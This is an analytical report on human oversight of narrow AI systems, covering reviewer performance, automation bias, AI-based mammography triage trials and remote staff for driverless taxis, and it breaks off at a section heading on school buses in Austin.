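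For an organisation that uses no AI and is considering it, what matters is whether people perform better with AI than alone. An organisation that already has a good system and is considering adding a human reviewer needs to compare the combination with whichever performs better alone, the person or the system.

Who was better alone made a large difference. Where people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

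| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This weakens the argument that narrow systems need supervision, or at least the version that requires a person to check each output, because as a system improves, the reviewer is less likely to outperform it.

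These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and the loss may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022–23. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, still found a loss across 420 papers on generative AI (which produces text, images or other content), almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The gain over people alone was 0.53, and the loss against the better of people alone or AI alone was −0.35.

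The second number is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, as few experiments had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In both analyses, results varied widely between experiments and many of the tasks involved more than catching errors, so a hospital can't use either average to judge whether its own reviewers help.

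Too little trust in the AI can also cause these losses. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. Sánchez describes a similar loss in medicine. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, the language model GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on difficult diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

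### Loss of skill

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show how working with a machine for months affects reviewers. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez reviews the study in detail.

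Detection may have fallen because the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it, but other explanations are possible because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been declining anyway. Once AI was in use, the examinations done without it may also have involved a different sort of patient. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but three months in one country can't show whether it lasts or whether it occurs in other kinds of work.

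The study also did not measure how well doctors catch the software's errors. The link is plausible, since a doctor who searches less carefully will find fewer of the adenomas that the software misses. However, in a randomised trial, similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was switched on. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return, if it has a plan for when the software is unavailable.

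### What might make review better

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes several remedies for weak review. Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's, practise regularly without the machine, and be tested with planted errors. The paper pairs each remedy with something an organisation can measure, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

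The argument for having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer is that people find it hard to ignore an answer once they have seen it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This support is indirect, because none of the experiments described above compared judging before seeing the answer with judging after.

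An independent judgement also helps only if the reviewer has the knowledge to make one. In that experiment, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion got the answer right just 29% of the time. Judging first would also slow reviewers down. In the aneurysm study, AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and radiologists who had to finish their own reading first would lose much of that saving. Software that presents evidence without recommending an answer may be a faster option. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that this kind of support left people's thresholds close to where they were without AI.

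Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Showing probabilities is sensible because reviewers can then spend more effort on doubtful outputs. But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing either confidence or explanations. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This does no harm if confident predictions are nearly always right, but it leaves confident errors almost unchecked.

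Reviewers may need feedback to learn how useful a machine's explanations are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (0.30), although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. No study had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

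Weather forecasters also get feedback much more easily than people in many other jobs. A radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer, and a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

General training in AI seems an unreliable safeguard against a machine's errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

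**Planted errors** let an organisation estimate h, the share of errors that reviewers catch. It can't otherwise know h, because nobody has noticed the errors that reviewers miss. It also has to measure f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn, or a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. Small samples can mislead too, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted. A reviewer who catches four planted errors out of four then gets an estimate of 90%, not 100%.

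*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. That is fair if the person never overrides it, but a low override rate is weak evidence of poor reviewing. In the worked example where missed errors and wrong overrides count equally, the ideal reviewer would overturn only about 13 of every 1,000 outputs, even though 50 are wrong.

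Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but they may simply make people overturn more decisions, including correct ones. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers with a specificity of 98%. The new readers, working without AI, caught 81%, but with a specificity of only 67%.

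In signal detection terms, the threshold dropped and d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, though the new readers had no earlier images or patient histories to help them. In practice, an organisation would plant errors in far fewer than half of all cases, and a handful would presumably have a much smaller effect. It should still watch whether its reviewers begin to reject more correct outputs.

**Reviewing fewer cases.** The condition for useful review suggests a different remedy, which is to send people only the cases where the machine is often wrong. Suppose the machine in the worked example can mark 100 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and these contain 40 of its 50 errors. The same reviewer, who increased the number of errors by checking every answer, would now catch 20 errors and make three correct answers wrong. Errors would fall from 50 to 33, and the reviewer would check only a tenth of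 the answers.

The experiments offer some support for dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 synthesis, combinations of the two did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this association may have other causes. Much depends on how accurate the machine's confidence scores are, because if it gives high scores to its worst errors, no person will review them.

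## Breast cancer screening: from two human readers to none for some images

Breast cancer screening shows what happens when people check fewer of an AI system's results. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial reduced this to one radiologist for most women, and a Spanish trial tested a strategy that left nearly two-thirds of examinations unread by radiologists. In September 2026, a German company received European certification for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it.

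### Double reading and the ways AI can enter it

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened this way, some of them with AI support. Of every 1,000 women, radiologists recalled about 42, took tissue samples from about ten and diagnosed cancer in about six.

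The second reader finds some cancers that the first one misses. But double reading doubles the work, even though many regions lack breast radiologists and nearly all the images are normal (Chae, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026). Even two readers miss some cancers. Interval cancers are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

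AI can enter double reading in four ways, and some products combine them:

- As a **marker**, it highlights suspicious areas for the radiologist.
- As a **second reader**, it replaces one of the two radiologists, and people settle any disagreement.
- As a **sorter**, it gives each examination a risk score that determines how many radiologists read it.
- As a **sole reader**, it reports clearly normal images without a radiologist.

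Replacing the second reader with AI saves less work than the drop in human readings suggests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports 46% fewer human readings at two centres but 53% more cases that needed a further decision, mostly because the AI and the radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists did. The results for patients are encouraging, though. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. England began a much larger test of this arrangement in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 screening sites (Yesil,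 *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).

### The MASAI trial: at least one radiologist for every woman

The best evidence on using AI to sort examinations comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

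*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the main results after two years of follow-up. The table also includes the numbers of cancers from ecancer's report.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
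| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers that many headlines attributed to AI could easily be due to chance. The figure comes from the ratio of 1.55 to 1.76, which is 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The reduction amounts to 11 women. For counts of rare events, the typical chance variation in the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. Here that is √(82 + 93), or about 13, which is larger than the observed difference.

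The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported screening was better than double reading or acceptably close to it. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept the AI strategy only if the confidence interval ruled out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The upper end of the interval was 18%, so the strategy narrowly met this standard. The result is still important because the AI group received far fewer human readings, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, though the researchers reported these differences only descriptively.

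The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be luck (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here was the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the two groups were alike at the start, many of the remaining 65 were presumably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier may save a life, but finding a harmless one is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. Two years of follow-up can't show how many cancers of each kind the AI group had.

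MASAI therefore supports removing the second radiologist from most examinations, but it didn't test removing the first. Its radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, which matters because less experienced ones more often follow a machine's wrong suggestions.

### The Córdoba trial: no radiologist for low-risk images

In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested the next step at a screening unit in Córdoba, Spain. They used Transpara 1.7, the same software as MASAI, on examinations of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

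The trial could do this safely because it had a paired design. Two other radiologists' readings without AI covered every woman's images, including the ones that the AI strategy left unread. If these readings led to a cancer diagnosis in a woman whom the software had classified as low risk, the researchers knew that the AI strategy would have missed that cancer. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a detailed summary of the trial, gives these results:

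| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found only by this strategy | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced reading work by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers overall. It also missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. Eleven of these were in images that no radiologist read, about one in every 1,800 such images. The other 13 were in images that radiologists read with AI support, so those misses were joint failures of the software and the radiologists.

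*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, gives a more favourable comparison: 11 cancers missed with the software against 54 missed without it. This leaves out the 13. Including them gives the fair comparison between the strategies, 24 against 54, which still favours AI. The company also notes that most of the 11 had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see.

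However, the extra cancers behind the net gain of 30 came from the third of examinations that radiologists read with AI support, not from leaving low-risk images unread. A programme that used the same support but still had people read the low-risk images might also find most of the 11 cancers. It would have to weigh finding those cancers against the work of nearly 40,000 more readings.

The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, also rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), well beyond the researchers' limit of a 5% increase. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. Roughly 220 more women were recalled and 30 more cancers were found, so about 190 more women went through the worry of a recall without having cancer. Deciding whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra recalls requires a judgement about harm, as does choosing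 the cut-off for a sepsis alert.

The results also differed by type of image. Almost half the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices. This group had nine of the 11 cancers in unread images, or about one missed cancer per 1,000 unread examinations, compared with one per 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a programme should set the threshold for each type separately. The gain in cancer detection came from ordinary mammograms, while detection with tomosynthesis hardly changed.

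In this paired trial, cancers that both the standard readers and the AI strategy missed stayed hidden. The researchers also couldn't compare interval cancers, because each woman had received both strategies. The count of eleven therefore includes only cancers that human readers would have caught, and the unread images may have contained others.

### A certificate to clear images alone

Transpara's European certificate doesn't cover this use. Vara, a Berlin firm whose software is already in use across much of Germany's screening programme, was the first company to obtain one that does. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received certification under the EU's medical device rules. If the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it may report it as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate covers only organised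 screening, not women who see a doctor because of a lump.

Certification allows programmes to use the software but does not require them to. National guidelines still determine who reads a mammogram, and Vara itself does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

An earlier example in medicine is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It works in ordinary primary care clinics, and no clinician has to interpret its result, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. IDx-DR reports both positive and negative results by itself, whereas Vara's software may report only negative results without a radiologist. Vara's unsupervised errors are therefore all missed cancers, because a radiologist still sees any false alarm and can correct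 it.

### What PRAIM tested

Vara describes PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, as important evidence for its certificate. The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested a different use of the software. Radiologists in the study read every examination, including those the software classified as normal, so it tested AI-supported double reading. Vara funded the study, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

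In PRAIM, the software put a "normal" tag on examinations that it rated very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for very suspicious examinations, which displayed a warning and marked the area only after the radiologist had judged the images and seen nothing wrong. This follows the advice that reviewers should make their own judgement before seeing the software's result. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were also correct.

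After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women. But PRAIM wasn't a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it for images tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This would have distorted a simple comparison so badly that Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis. Their checks suggest the new method removed the distortion, though randomisation would have been more convincing.

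The Next Web's objection is right about the study's design, but PRAIM's data still provide some evidence about unread images. In a calculation after the study, Eisemann and colleagues treated every examination tagged normal as though nobody had read it. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, the recall rate 15% lower, and the reading work 56.7% lower.

Radiologists read the 262,055 examinations that the software tagged as normal. They recalled 3,067 of these women and found cancer in 45, so the other 3,022 were recalled needlessly, about 67 for each cancer found. If all errors count equally, as in the worked example of the reviewer who made a good machine worse, reading these images did more harm than good. It reduces total harm only if a missed cancer is more than 67 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would say it is, especially as only 168 of the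 3,067 women had a biopsy.

The main drawback is then the reading time. With two readers per examination, it took more than 11,000 readings to find each of the 45 cancers, and a programme short of radiologists might save more lives by using that time elsewhere. The readings were brief, with radiologists spending a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on one without a tag or warning.

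The radiologists may have missed cancers because of the normal tag. When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, they found cancer in about 13 of every 100,000 women with a normal tag, compared with 23 when neither used it. This looks like automation bias, but the difference is based on 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and the radiologists recalled these women about equally often in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%). The 45 cancers are also a minimum, because the study hadn't yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

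PRAIM therefore makes it plausible that Vara's software can clear images safely, and the Córdoba trial tested this approach with a competitor's product. Neither tested Vara's software clearing images in daily use, and according to the vendor RT Medical, no peer-reviewed study has done so yet.

### How soon monitoring would notice a problem

Vara attributes its certificate less to the accuracy of its AI than to ATMON, a second system that monitors the AI. ATMON sets the threshold at each screening site and tracks the condition of the software, changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance figures, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. When these measures go outside set limits, ATMON switches the whole site back to having radiologists read every image.

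For the cleared images, system-level monitoring replaces case-by-case review. Software does much of the monitoring, while people set the limits and take over when something goes wrong. Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots. The comparison is a little generous, because pilots can look out of the window while the autopilot is flying, but no radiologist looks at the cleared images.

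Google's experience in London shows why such a system is necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect any woman's care. The researchers had chosen its thresholds using older data, including images from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI had flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers had flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. New thresholds reduced the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

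Excess recalls become noticeable within days, but missed cancers take much longer to appear. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 120 cancers. If the Córdoba rate applied, the software would clear about seven women a year whose cancers a radiologist would have found. If a fault doubled that to 14, the site would find 113 cancers instead of 120, but the count would vary by about 11 from year to year anyway, so the detection rate alone would not reveal the fault.

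Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images would be of limited help, because at one cancer in 1,800 images, a sample of 1,000 is more likely than not to contain no cancers. Interval cancers eventually show whether the AI is missing cancers, but a programme may have to wait two years for them and combine figures from many sites.

Monitoring therefore has to rely largely on indirect signs. The same site screens about 385 women a week. If the software usually clears 60% of them and suddenly clears 70%, the difference is about 39 women, four times the normal chance variation. Staff could find out within a week that something had changed, but not whether any of the additional women had cancer. A sensible system would return the site to human reading before investigating. Vara's announcements do not give the limits that trigger this, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive ATMON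 is.

Falling back on full double reading also requires enough radiologists. If the software clears 60% of a site's examinations and two radiologists read each of the rest, a return to full double reading immediately requires two and a half times as many readings. A programme that has used the software to cut its staff may not have enough radiologists to do them. Those who remain could also be out of practice with ordinary images, if the loss of skill that researchers suspect among Polish colonoscopy doctors occurs in breast screening too.

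### Training data, missing groups and new scanners

Breast screening has better labels than sepsis prediction, because a biopsy can usually establish whether a suspicious area is cancer. Vara trained its models on more than two million images, with labels from radiologists' reports and biopsies. Radiologists outlined the suspicious areas in more than 200,000 of the images. The developers also used later screenings to confirm that images labelled "normal" had been normal, which guards against teaching the models to treat missed cancers as normal.

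Transpara 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with cancers confirmed by biopsy, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The details of its training data are a trade secret. ecancer reports that the examinations used to develop and test the MASAI system came from more than ten countries, but a buyer can't check how many came from women like the women the buyer screens.

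MASAI took place in one country and didn't record race or ethnicity. PRAIM included only women aged 50 to 69, while European programmes are extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's system across ethnic groups, ages and levels of deprivation in 115,973 British women and found no clear pattern of worse performance, but some groups were very small. Only 1,132 women were of mixed ethnicity, of whom roughly 20 would have had cancer at the average rate. For that group, the researchers couldn't rule out that the AI was meaningfully less sensitive than a human reader.

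A change of scanner can matter as much as a change of population. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model by the same manufacturer. As with AIFS after ECMWF upgraded its physical model, an upgrade can produce inputs unlike the data a system learned from. Here the AI erred towards caution. With another scanner it might recall too few women, and software allowed to clear images alone would then miss more cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* warns that most studies have tested an AI at one site with a single device, so they can't show how well its results carry over to other sites and devices.

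Software updates raise a similar difficulty. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The area under the curve for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 with version 1.7 to 0.976 with version 2.1. Both MASAI and the Córdoba trial used 1.7, and a score of 7 may not mean the same thing in a newer version, so a programme that upgrades to the better version has to check the threshold again before leaving images unread.

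### Who answers for a cancer in an image nobody read

If two radiologists miss a cancer, an expert can later examine the mammogram and judge whether a competent reader should have seen it, but there is no reader to hold responsible if nobody read it. RT Medical notes that in most countries a radiology report is a medical act tied to a licensed doctor. Certification establishes that a device is safe enough to sell, not who is liable for its mistakes. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires, although that requirement won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Overseeing a system also doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake on a single image.

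Elías-Cabot and colleagues want further studies of the legal and safety questions, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that they also consider automatic image-quality checks and continuous surveillance of the AI necessary before a programme leaves images unread by humans. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading.

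It would be unfair to blame a radiologist who never saw the image. The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible if the software was defective, for example if it failed on a scanner it was supposed to support. But many of these cancers will be missed even when everything works as designed. A programme that uses the Córdoba threshold can expect to miss about one cancer for every 1,800 images it clears. The programme chose that threshold and benefited from the radiologists' time it saved, so it has the strongest reason to take responsibility for those cancers, much as a health service answers for its decision to screen every three years instead of every two.

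Women should also be told before screening that Vara's software might give them a clear result without any person looking at their mammograms, and whether they can ask for a person to look. The PRAIM sites informed women that they were using AI, but two radiologists still read every woman's mammogram.

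## Driverless taxis: from safety drivers to remote staff

A car may have to brake within a fraction of a second, so a person can't approve each of its decisions in advance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Their safety record is strong evidence against the claim that a person must check every output of a narrow system. But the taxis still rely on people, and two of Waymo's best-known failures involved staff whose job was to help them.

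Companies have supervised automated cars in four main ways, roughly in this order:

- **A driver who must watch** sits at the wheel while the software steers and brakes. Tesla owners use the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software this way.
- **A safety driver** does the same job in a test car, as a paid employee who has to catch the errors of unfinished software.
- **Remote staff** sit in an office and answer questions that the car sends when its software is uncertain.
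- **Fleet staff** track all the cars together, and can change the software, suspend the service or order every car to pull over. This is system-level monitoring.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

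The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away, which left ample room to stop. But the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path.

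The software detected the imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Uber was relying on the safety driver to prevent a crash, but she was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme until about a second before impact.

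The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

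*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest person, even when that person had little real control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Tempe case fits only in part, because the safety driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, staying alert for an error that may not come for hours, and had removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that might have made up for a lapse.

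### Answering a question is not steering

A remote driver watches video from the car and operates its steering and brakes over a network. Delays make this dangerous. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, a car travelling at 30 mph has moved more than three metres, and it moves further while the driver's command travels back.

Remote assistance avoids this problem because the software keeps driving. For example, staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can suggest how to respond to an unusual road closure, but the lorry acts on the suggestion only if its software can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the road, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. That document was one of seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the use of remote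 staff.

Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar system. Its agents respond to requests from cars rather than watching them for problems. An available agent answers within seconds, and the software can reject the answer. Requests range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle, and the software resolves the vast majority before an agent responds. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training.

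Remote staff have different roles at other companies. According to Tesla's reply, its staff may take direct control of a taxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet as well as answering requests, and the company reduces the number of taxis in service if staff become too busy.

In February 2026, about 70 Waymo agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, Human Progress reports, before loosening the rule. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, so each hour of an agent's time covered about 340 miles:

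4,000,000 ÷ (70 × 168 hours) ≈ 340

People plainly aren't driving these cars from an office, but an agent's answer can matter a great deal even if such answers are rare. The ratio doesn't show how often an agent's answer changes what a car does, and Waymo told Markey that this figure was a trade secret.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

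| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the three most serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying number is about 0.6 to 9, far below 58.

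Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, and calculates crash rates for human drivers from police records and estimates of miles driven. It leaves motorways out of the human rates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo calculates the results itself but releases the data so that others can check them.

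Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The company makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

A more serious objection is that the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety equipment. Careful drivers in new cars would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate their crash rate directly. If such drivers had only a third as many serious crashes as the average, they would still have had about 19 over this distance, compared with Waymo's three. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and it provides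 no evidence about driving in snow, because the cities where Waymo operates get very little.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on US roads in that time, so 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths at the national rate.

These figures measure the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff in areas that Waymo chose. Engineers class the system as Level 4, which means it handles all the driving and can stop safely by itself, but only in certain places or conditions. Choosing those places is a form of oversight because it limits distribution shift. For example, a taxi that stays in Phoenix doesn't have to drive through a Boston blizzard. The results support removing the driver under these conditions, but they can't show how the same cars would perform without remote staff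 to guide them.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

The software was designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and requested confirmation faster than staff could respond. Cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

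A small increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, they keep up. At 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than four minutes for an answer that should have taken seconds.

Sending people just the doubtful cases works only if those cases arrive at a manageable rate. A power cut makes thousands of cases doubtful at once, all for the same reason. The cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

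Fleet staff limited the damage. Waymo suspended the service in the area, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Part of the remedy for overloaded human oversight was therefore to reduce the need for it. That is reasonable if the software handles these junctions well, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it does, but it also removes a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile.

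### School buses in Austin

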